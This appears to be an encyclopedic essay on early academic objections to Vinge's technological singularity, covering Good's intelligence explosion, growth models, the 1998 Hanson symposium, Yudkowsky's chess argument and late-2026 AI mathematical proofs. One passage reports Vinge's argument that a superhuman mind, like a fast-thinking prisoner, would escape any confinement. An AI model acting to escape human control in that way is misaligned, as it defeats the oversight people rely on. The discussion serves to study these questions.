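# Early academic objections to the technological singularity and the limits of forecasting an intelligence explosion

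## What Vinge forecast and why

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive technological progress, and people's existing models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that progress would then accelerate beyond human understanding. From 1998 to about 2009, a scattered group of economists, physicists, computer scientists and philosophers objected. Some denied that the future would become unknowable. Others doubted that smarter designers would mean faster progress, or that anyone could predict a date by extrapolating past trends in computing. Some of Vinge's claims were narrower than the word "singularity" suggests, so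 the details of his case matter for judging whether the objections apply to it.

### Good's argument of 1965

The central argument was older than Vinge's essay. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This process of AI systems repeatedly improving AI systems is now called recursive self-improvement.

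Good's premises imply that each machine will be better than its predecessor, but they do not specify how much better or how long each generation will take. If each generation adds half the improvement of the one before, the machines improve forever, but their total gain never exceeds twice the first. An explosion needs a further premise, that the gains hold steady or grow from one generation to the next, and much of the later dispute concerns that premise.

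Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which does not refute his argument, since the timing of the first machine was a separate guess, but does give reason to doubt new dates attached to the same reasoning. His guess that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry has aged better. He declined to guess about the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design.

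### From hardware to a date

By his own account, in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge first put the idea in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The full case came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. There Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

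- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

Vinge drew confidence from having several routes, since the forecast could survive the failure of any one. He suspected that the third, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than pure AI, because humans had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. But the routes are less independent than they look, since all except the biological one depend on better computer hardware. His main evidence was that hardware performance had followed a remarkably steady curve for decades. The best-known form of this trend is Moore's law, the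 observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. People often stretch the law to cover speed and price.

To turn a hardware trend into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much hardware a mind requires. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines disagreed about this. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, so that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles steadily every two years, a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years to close and a factor of ten billion about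 66, so disagreement about neurons alone moves the date by more than four decades.

Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He gave no separate estimate for how long the software would take. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge avoided that ambiguity by giving calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that window remain.

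Vinge did not think anyone could stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such work only ensures that someone else makes the advance first.

### The runaway and the opaque wall

Vinge expected faster progress after that point by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time, whereas humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this view, a mind that could run such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. It would also create even more intelligent minds, on an even shorter time scale. Vinge imagined the transition taking perhaps a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

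This adds to Good's argument a reason why the generations should get shorter. But it is still an analogy. It shows that one past change in the method of search brought an enormous speed-up, not whether faster thinking would solve the next problems.

In 1998, critics objected most to Vinge's claim about the limits of foresight. He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science, had once placed incomprehensible futures millions of years away but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" only decades off. He used the word "singularity" to convey this limit. Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had used the word in conversation in the 1950s for a point in ever-accelerating progress beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he himself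 considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he said, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

How unpredictable the future becomes depends on what kind of superhuman mind emerges. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He gave the example of a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought passes in about half a minute of theirs. He argued that such a prisoner would surely find a way out, and that people therefore could not keep a superhuman machine confined. "Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is qualitatively better. To illustrate it, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

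The hardware trend Vinge cited is a good reason to expect faster minds, once there are minds to speed up, but a much weaker reason to expect minds of a different kind. Vinge called the latter strong superhumanity and admitted that it was hard to describe. Yet he thought it gave the best guide to the world after the singularity, so his claim that the future would be unknowable depended on the part of his forecast that the hardware trend supported least.

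### How the forecast could fail

Vinge also described a world without a singularity. He allowed that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right to argue against the possibility of machine minds, or that the high estimates of what a neuron computes might be right. In either case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because each generation of chips needs more automated design than the last and the automation would not be good enough. People would have superb signal processing, but no machine would ever develop a mind. This would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

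In his 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge named his favourite among the possible reasons the singularity might fail to arrive. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware a thousand times better yields software worth 3 units, hardware a million times better yields 6, and a billion times better yields 9. Exponential gains in hardware would then produce only linear gains in what computers can do. Vinge offered this as what analysts in 2050 might say if the singularity had not arrived. He did not assert that it was true, and he conceded that he had no measure of "effectiveness". He suggested that repeated collapses of large software projects would be a symptom of the Counterpoint, while a turn from deterministic engineering to biological,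 non-deterministic methods would point towards the singularity.

In his 2005 talks, Vinge still treated the singularity as conditional. He told programmers at the USENIX conference that exponential hardware growth might collapse in a catastrophe, level off or continue, and that only continued growth would lead to the singularity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he described the singularity as "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely outcome barring catastrophe. He had sounded more certain in his 1993 essay, where he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will.

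### Three growth curves

Vinge used the phrase "exponential runaway" loosely. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed mathematical models of the singularity in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He found no quantitative model in Vinge's 1993 essay and noted that the kind of feedback Vinge described may or may not reach infinity in a finite time, depending on the exact formula. Three formulas recur in the dispute. Let X be the quantity that grows.

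Under *exponential growth*, the yearly increase in a quantity X is proportional to X, so its doubling time stays constant. Under *hyperbolic growth*, the increase is proportional to a higher power of X, such as its square, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity on a finite date. Under *logistic growth*, the increase is proportional both to X and to the gap between X and a ceiling. This produces an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, climbs fastest at half the ceiling and then levels off.

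All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every 20 years. The hyperbola is 100/(100 − t), where t is the year. The logistic curve starts at nearly the same rate as the exponential and has a ceiling of 17.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 8 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 16 | 5 | 8.5 |
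| 99 | 31 | 100 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 32 | infinite | 11.3 |
| 160 | 256 | no value | 16 |

After 20 years the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 6 percent, which is less than the error in most historical data. After 160 years they differ by a factor of 16. The hyperbola is the slowest of the three for most of the century. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last few years before it becomes infinite. Early data therefore give little basis for choosing a formula, yet the forecast depends almost entirely on that choice.

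A real quantity such as output or computing power does not become infinite, so a hyperbolic law has to fail before the date at which it predicts infinity. Sandberg did not think this was a reason to reject such models. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists read them as marking the limits of the theory. Read the same way, the infinity in a hyperbolic model is a sign that some other process takes over near the date. This is compatible with Vinge's position. He said in 1998 that his singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the name.

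### Kurzweil's different claim

Many later critics targeted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" appeared in a book in 1999, an essay in 2001 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. According to this law, technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, or faster, across successive technologies. In Sandberg's summary, progress is exponential because the more capable methods from one stage of an evolutionary process help to create the next. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of exponential growth. Any particular technology, such as the shrinking of transistors, delivers exponential growth only until its potential runs out. A new technology then takes over, and overall growth continues. Kurzweil therefore expects individual technologies to follow S-curves, and he does not see them as evidence against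 his law.

The mathematics is short. Kurzweil lets the speed of technological progress be proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, W, and lets knowledge grow in proportion to that speed. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then multiplies the growth of knowledge by the resources available for computing, N, which grow exponentially on their own:

dW/dt = c · N(t) · W

The solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so it is very steep but finite at every date. Sandberg saw no clear reason why N should grow steadily regardless of W, since more knowledge would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for the computers. With any such feedback from W to N, the equation behaves like the hyperbolic case and reaches infinity at a finite date. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil ruled out the faster laws for the time being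 because he thought infinite information unlikely, a judgement that does not follow from the equations.

Kurzweil and Vinge both expected machines to surpass people, but they made different claims about it. Kurzweil treated superhuman machines as a point on a long historical curve, which he traced through many technologies and back into biological evolution, while Vinge was concerned with what happens once superhuman intelligence exists. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. He predicts in detail what engineers will be able to build on the way, whereas Vinge saw a limit to what could be predicted. They also differed about speed. In 2005 Vinge listed Kurzweil among the writers who described a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years. Vinge thought a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours, was plausible and even likely.

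Because of this difference, evidence that innovation as a whole is slowing down, or that the overall curve of progress is an S-curve, counts directly against Kurzweil's argument. It counts against Vinge's only so far as it shows that hardware will stall before anyone builds a superhuman mind. If a superhuman mind did appear after a century of slowing progress, the slowdown would not affect Vinge's argument about what follows.

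### Bostrom's three claims and the symposium of 1998

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction that helps separate such objections. In *Singularity and Predictability* (Bostrom, 1998), he observed that writers used "the singularity" to mean at least three things. *Verticality* is a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, though the word usually means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *Unpredictability* is a time beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three would happen. Bostrom asked whether, if only the first two came true, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He called this a purely verbal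 question, but thought that people would misunderstand one another until they settled it.

Some of these claims could also be true without the others. If machines surpassed people but factories, experiments and institutions limited the economy to a modest speedup, Superintelligence would be true without Verticality. Bostrom gave the example of a world with mature nanotechnology, able to build almost anything molecule by molecule, but no superintelligence to design what it builds. Progress would be very fast by present standards, but he would still not call it a singularity. Most objections from the following decade apply much more to one claim than to the others. Doubts about software concern Superintelligence, while doubts about growth curves and self-improvement mostly concern Verticality.

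Vinge conceded some ground in his reply, calling verticality only a "plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. His idea was essentially that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This position is easier to defend than his 1993 essay but harder to test, because neither claim includes a firm date or a rate of growth. The window of 2005 to 2030 is still the part of his forecast that can be checked by date.

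Bostrom wrote his comment for a 1998 symposium organised by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson recounts that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, limited each comment to 1,500 words. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September he, the commentators and anyone else who wished to join debated the subject on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Good, Moravec, Stent and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not respond. Several of those who did respond were sympathetic to the idea, and Bostrom began by saying that he closely agreed with much of what Vinge had said. The symposium was held online and was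 not refereed. Later objections appeared in refereed journals such as *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, where the physicist Theodore Modis published his case for an S-curve in 2002.

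## The 1998 dispute over whether the future becomes unknowable

Vinge had put his claim about foresight most bluntly in *Wired* magazine. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that he chose the name "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". His favourite comparison was with a goldfish, which has no idea what the people around its bowl are doing and could not learn, however much time or teaching it had. If superhuman minds are to people as people are to goldfish, nobody today can say anything useful about the world those minds will make.

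Most people Vinge talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine of human-level intelligence. The commentators at Hanson's 1998 symposium mostly granted that one could be built, and Vinge noted in his reply that they objected most often to his claim that the future would become unknowable. Hanson, Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Damien Sullivan, a regular on the Extropians list, each disputed it on different grounds.

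### Goldfish, insects and general reasoners

Hanson thought the goldfish analogy treated intelligence as a single scale, on which no creature can understand those far above it. He thought the sciences of mind instead suggested a sharp break between general and restricted systems. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, from far more restricted ones. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. Humans can think abstractly, so they should be able to understand a sufficiently detailed description of an unfamiliar mind. As an example, he cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

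In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a list post from that July, Hanson (1998) had described a "zoo of possible minds" that people could already imagine with existing concepts. They could ask which kinds would be feasible, which would be worth building and which would spread. The details would become unclear, as they usually do in forecasts. For the future to be unknowable in Vinge's sense, a much stronger claim must hold: before the world has filled much of the zoo, it must start producing creatures that present concepts cannot describe, and those creatures must be the ones that matter.

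Sullivan based his argument on the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do the same, so Sullivan thought a superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a computer with sixteen megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He proposed that all sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility". He also thought the opposing view was incoherent because of how its supporters use the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal Turing machine can carry out every effective procedure. They rely on the thesis to argue that computers can have minds, but then imagine a computer mind that does something no computer can do. Sullivan admitted that if he was wrong, he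 might never know it.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because a person could carry out by hand every step of a program that plays superb chess and still have no idea why any of its moves is good. "Enough time" could also be very long. At one step per second, a billion steps take more than thirty years, while a desktop computer of 1998 ran through them in a few seconds. Another list post from July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*, accepted that a detailed understanding of a superintelligence might be obsolete by the time anyone reached it, like an old processor's attempt to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day, but held that it would still be understanding. That is a fair answer to the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible in principle, but it is little help in making a forecast.

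Hal Finney, another participant in the list discussion, argued from the animal's side of the analogy. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts embody a rough model of the world, which works on humans in as much detail as insects need. Butterflies flee large animals, including people, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around humans. Likewise, people might correctly predict some of a superhuman's behaviour while knowing nothing of its mental life. Finney's reply holds even if Sullivan was wrong about general reasoners. But natural selection tested the louse's model against humans over many generations, and people will have no such history with the first superhuman minds.

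### Predicting from values and from limits

Bostrom had distinguished unpredictability from speed and superintelligence, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He called this a very strong claim, because it means both that people know nothing about the world after the singularity and that they cannot learn anything about it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to influence events, because no present action would have foreseeable effects. This is more a reason to hope the claim is false than evidence against it, so Bostrom also offered a way to make predictions.

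Bostrom's method starts from values. He argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what those minds want. A superintelligence will then use advanced technology to reshape the world to suit itself. A forecaster can therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would maximise each one. Bostrom expected history to run along one of a fairly small number of "tracks" towards such a state. He thought some predictions needed even less information. A superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several competed, forecasters could use economics to predict part of their behaviour. The claim about space contradicted Vinge, who had suggested to Kelly that alien civilisations might be silent because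 they had become too weird to contact. In his 1998 reply, Vinge conceded that self-destruction would explain the silence better.

The argument is weakest where it infers the machine's goals from its builders' goals. Bostrom allowed that an accident could give a superintelligence unintended values, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake. If nobody knows how to give a machine chosen values, or how to check which ones it has, unintended values become the normal outcome and the list of tracks grows too long to be useful. Bostrom also accepted that people might know what a superintelligence values and still be unable to work out which physical arrangement would maximise it, or to imagine living in that arrangement.

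Nielsen asked what "unknowable" meant. He took it to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that prediction rarely involves certainty. Nobody was certain in 1996 that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Predicting means assigning unequal probabilities to different futures, and one way to do that is to rule some out. A forecaster can do so without any insight into a superhuman mind, by identifying things that no mind could do.

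Some of these limits come from physics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also signal into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think that nobody can do either. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so a limit on all future technology had gone unnoticed for half a century.

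Nielsen's example from computer science was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The input is a short description of an enormous circuit of logic gates, and the task is to find the circuit's output. A few pages of description can specify more gates than the visible universe has atoms. Computer scientists had proved that an ordinary computer cannot solve this problem efficiently. Nielsen wrote that they had proved the same for quantum computers, but they only believed it. In 1998 nobody had even ruled out that a computer allowed to toss coins could solve every problem of this class quickly.

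Nielsen admitted that such constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve. His examples refute the literal claim that nothing is knowable, but they leave open most of what people would want to know, such as whether a superintelligence would leave them alone.

### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

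Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this view, and made the milder claim instead that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In a list post of 16 September, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), he added that this left the form of the post-human world entirely open.

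Vinge wrote that his intuition still made him support the strong version, partly because of analogies with distributed computer systems, whose processes lack the fixed boundaries of a human self. But over the previous five or ten years he had also come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and makes decisions using a vast non-conscious machinery that works like extraordinarily good intuition. He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine.

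Vinge also conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. He had once suggested that any goal humans can state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity. That suggestion was itself a forecast about life after the singularity, and he could make it without knowing how anyone would reach those goals.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson thought the dispute was now about timing. He believed most thoughtful people would accept that descendants a billion years from now are very hard to envision. But Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson thought he had given no real analysis to support this. By the middle of the month, Hanson had stopped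 trying to centre the debate on Vinge's concept, which seemed to him to mean that big changes will follow superhumans. The complaint was fair, because "less understandable" does not specify how much harder to understand the future must become.

In later interviews, Vinge returned to his stronger wording. After retiring from his university post, he told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In a 2008 conversation with Orban (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*), he said he was more inclined than most people to think we can't see beyond the singularity, and he repeated his goldfish comparison.

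### Yudkowsky and the stronger chess player

In 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI, had gone further than Vinge. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He worked out a position between Vinge and the critics in two October 2008 essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*.

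If you could predict every move a much stronger chess player would make, you could play those moves yourself and be just as good. So a stronger player must make some moves you don't predict. This is close to the argument Vinge had lacked, and it applies to any skill where knowing the right action is enough to perform it.

You can still predict some things about an agent whose actions you can't predict. Yudkowsky imagined the world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move will choose whatever looks best to him, whichever of the two is moving. But if he believes Kasparov is stronger, he can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A player who moves at random is just as hard to predict move by move, but loses. Yudkowsky later named this combination of ignorance about actions and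 confidence about results "Vingean uncertainty".

This supports Bostrom's method, since a forecaster who knows a superintelligence's goal can expect it to achieve that goal without knowing how. But chess meets three conditions that the wider world may not: the rules fix each player's goal, they guarantee that a win is possible at the start, and nothing that happens on the board matters to anyone after the game. Outside chess, the machine's goal may be unknown or impossible, and the means may matter more than the end. Someone who asks a superintelligence to halve the cost of electricity can perhaps count on cheap electricity, but can't predict what the machine will do to the rivers, the power companies and the law to achieve it.

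The method also does not predict discoveries. Someone in 1998 might reasonably have expected a superhuman mathematician to find the fastest way to multiply two numbers. They still would not have known how fast that way would be, because the answer depends on mathematics and not on what the mathematician wants. For such questions, the forecaster has to rely on Nielsen's limits instead.

### Believed limits and proved limits

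In late 2026 AI systems began to settle questions about those limits. On 6 October the AI company OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a new way to multiply. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist (someone who studies how many steps a computation needs), described the results the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

The school method takes roughly n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that nothing was faster, until a 23-year-old student found a quicker method in 1960. After further improvements, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm in 2021 that takes on the order of n log n steps. An AI-generated algorithm improves on this, taking on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε in the first version is 2^(−182).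 Experts had widely believed, without proof, that n log n was the best possible.

For numbers a trillion digits long, that exponent saves less than one part in 10^54, before any overheads. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, still considered the gap enormous, because each record of the previous half-century had improved on the last by a factor that grows far more slowly than any power of log n. He added that most of the other results in the release, unlike this one, were expected to be true.

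Anyone who had put "no machine will multiply faster than n log n" on Nielsen's list of exclusions would therefore have been wrong. Vitalik Buterin writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that AI has also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles need a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size.

Experts erred in the opposite direction about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians had been lowering the known upper limit on ω since the late 1960s. Most experts expected no barrier above 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω was 2, which would mean that multiplying matrices takes almost as few steps as writing them down. In November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

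The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, shows how a proved limit differs from a believed one. The standard method dates from 1965 and takes about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that mathematicians had proved that N log N operations were necessary, but only under certain restrictions. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, applies only to circuits in which no constant is larger than one. Those theorems still hold, but the wider belief that N log N was necessary without any restriction was false. OpenAI proved in November that about N√(log N) operations are enough and that no circuit can use fewer. For a million samples, this could reduce the number of operations by at most a factor of four or five.

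The new lower limit is also conditional, since it covers only linear circuits, in which every gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and does not count the work of moving data or reading memory. Within that model, it applies to every future machine, however intelligent. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepted the proof of the limit, and within a day a blogger had rebuilt the formal proof on a home computer and found no gaps.

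So Nielsen's method works when the forecaster uses theorems and reads their conditions, and is much less reliable when the forecaster relies on experts' confidence. He had also hoped that solving the open problems of complexity theory would show what a dominant AI could not do. This has started to happen, though AI systems are supplying the proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November OpenAI and Anthropic each proved Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, and implies that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it in a reasonable number of steps as the grid grows. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded it as an easier problem to attempt before P ≠ NP, one of the problems Nielsen had named.

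### Whether people can follow the proofs

These results also bear on the argument between Vinge and Hanson, because they come from machines that now outdo people at one abstract activity. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. OpenAI's model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". But when she asked the model Astra for two of the key claims, it assembled them from passages scattered through the text, and she thought there was a lot to learn from the machines.

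Harvey was one of the few people who fully understood the 2021 multiplication algorithm, on which the new one builds. He gave up on reading the AI's paper and questioned Claude Fable 5.1 about it instead. After two weeks of very hard work he had understood a small fraction, while the model seemed to take in the whole paper within minutes. He wondered whether the problem was the exposition or human readers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to understand. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at a line every second, day and night. Mathematicians can know that such a theorem is true by checking its statement and trusting the program, but still not know why it is true.

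This is fairly described as "qualitatively less understandable" but not as "unknowable". By asking questions, Harvey gradually got answers he could follow, much as Hanson had predicted. Three weeks after the October release, the complexity theorist Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, which explains the fast matrix method to colleagues. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a proof, unlike a plan in business or war, stays the same while people study it. Even in mathematics, the delay has begun to matter. When Buterin published a step-by-step explanation of the multiplication algorithm for general readers in early December, he noted that the algorithm was already out of date.

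## Hanson and More on why smarter designers need not speed up

Hanson found two main claims in Vinge's essay: that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, and that smarter beings would produce still smarter ones, faster each time. The second claim is Good's intelligence explosion, and it depends on the premise Good left out, that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Hanson argued that people's experience of learning and design gives little support for that premise. The philosopher Max More doubted the second claim for a different reason.

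### The engineer who becomes 1% smarter

Hanson thought some people were imagining a single engineer repeatedly working to make itself 1% smarter. They assume that an engineer who is 1% smarter does any mental task 1% faster, and that each 1% improvement is as hard as the last. Under these assumptions, intelligence reaches infinity on a finite date.

Suppose the first improvement takes one week. The second then takes 1/1.01 weeks, the third 1/1.01² weeks, and so on. The total time for infinitely many improvements is

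1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks.

Now suppose each improvement is 1% harder than the one before. The extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra ability, every step takes a week, and the engineer's ability grows exponentially. If each improvement is 2% harder, every step takes about 1% longer than the last. The engineer still improves for ever and meets no ceiling, but each doubling of its ability takes about twice as long as the previous one. Seventy steps of 1% double the engineer's ability, so the three cases compare as follows, in weeks:

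| Each step compared with the last | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 51 | 25 | 13 |
| 1% harder | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2% harder | 100 | 200 | 398 |

In all three cases the engineer redesigns itself and uses every gain in the next redesign. An intelligence explosion follows only if its ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next step, though a small margin is enough. If each step were 0.9% harder than the last, infinitely many steps would again fit into a finite time of 1,010 weeks, a little over 19 years.

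Hanson expected improvements to get harder because designers make the easiest ones first. He relied on past cases of learning and design, rather than a proof, to argue that difficulty would rise as fast as ability. His objection therefore depends on how closely those cases resemble a machine that redesigns itself.

### Schools, factories, IQ scores and chips

Students get smarter as they learn, and they also learn how to learn. Yet the value of extra schooling eventually falls, which Hanson explained by saying that schools teach the most valuable concepts first. A machine would have the same reason to make its most valuable improvements first. But the comparison fits an AI system that reads more textbooks better than one that replaces its own method of learning, because students cannot rebuild the brains they learn with.

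Hanson also pointed out that factory workers' productivity typically improves more and more slowly, following a power law. Under such a law, each doubling of experience brings the same percentage gain. Suppose each doubling of the number of units made cuts the time per unit by 20%. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. There is a feedback loop, because workers who work faster also gain experience faster. Even so, with these figures productivity grows only about as fast as the square root of time. It would become infinite in a finite time only if each doubling of experience cut the time per unit by more than half. The example shows that feedback alone does not produce acceleration, but it is a poor guide to how fast a machine would improve, because the workers are practising one fixed task.

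His third case was the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Hanson wrote that the world had learned better ways to think and teach, but that scores had risen steadily instead of accelerating. This is probably his weakest comparison. An IQ score ranks people against one another and has no fixed relation to how much work they can do, so a steady rise in points could accompany almost any trend in ability. Also, most of the people with higher scores were not working on ways to raise scores further.

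Computer chips are a much closer match. Hanson argued that for decades, computers and better communication had made engineers much "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks had become harder too. Sullivan described the loop on the Extropians list, where engineers use one chip to design a faster one, which then helps them design the next. He saw no reason for this process to be explosive rather than merely exponential.

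A good reply to this example is that the tools did only part of the work. If software does half of a design job instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the whole job goes only twice as fast, however good the software becomes. A machine that could do the whole job would remove this human bottleneck. But Hanson also believed that the doubling time for computer hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it, which strengthens his case. If the workforce grew and its tools improved while the pace stayed the same, then difficulty was rising faster than the tools alone could offset. Hanson had no figures for the workforce and asked the list whether anyone else did.

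The most direct evidence comes from attempts to build self-improving programs. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat had written EURISKO, a program that discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields, but he could not get it to find good ones for itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, wrote that attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. These failures were good reason to doubt that anyone would soon start a cycle of self-improvement. They are weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because failing at the first improvement does not show how hard the hundredth would be.

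### More's doubt about human-level machines

Unlike most people Vinge had talked to, More had no doubt that someone would eventually build a human-level machine. He accepted that faster hardware would then easily produce weak superhumanity, but he doubted that a qualitatively better mind would follow quickly.

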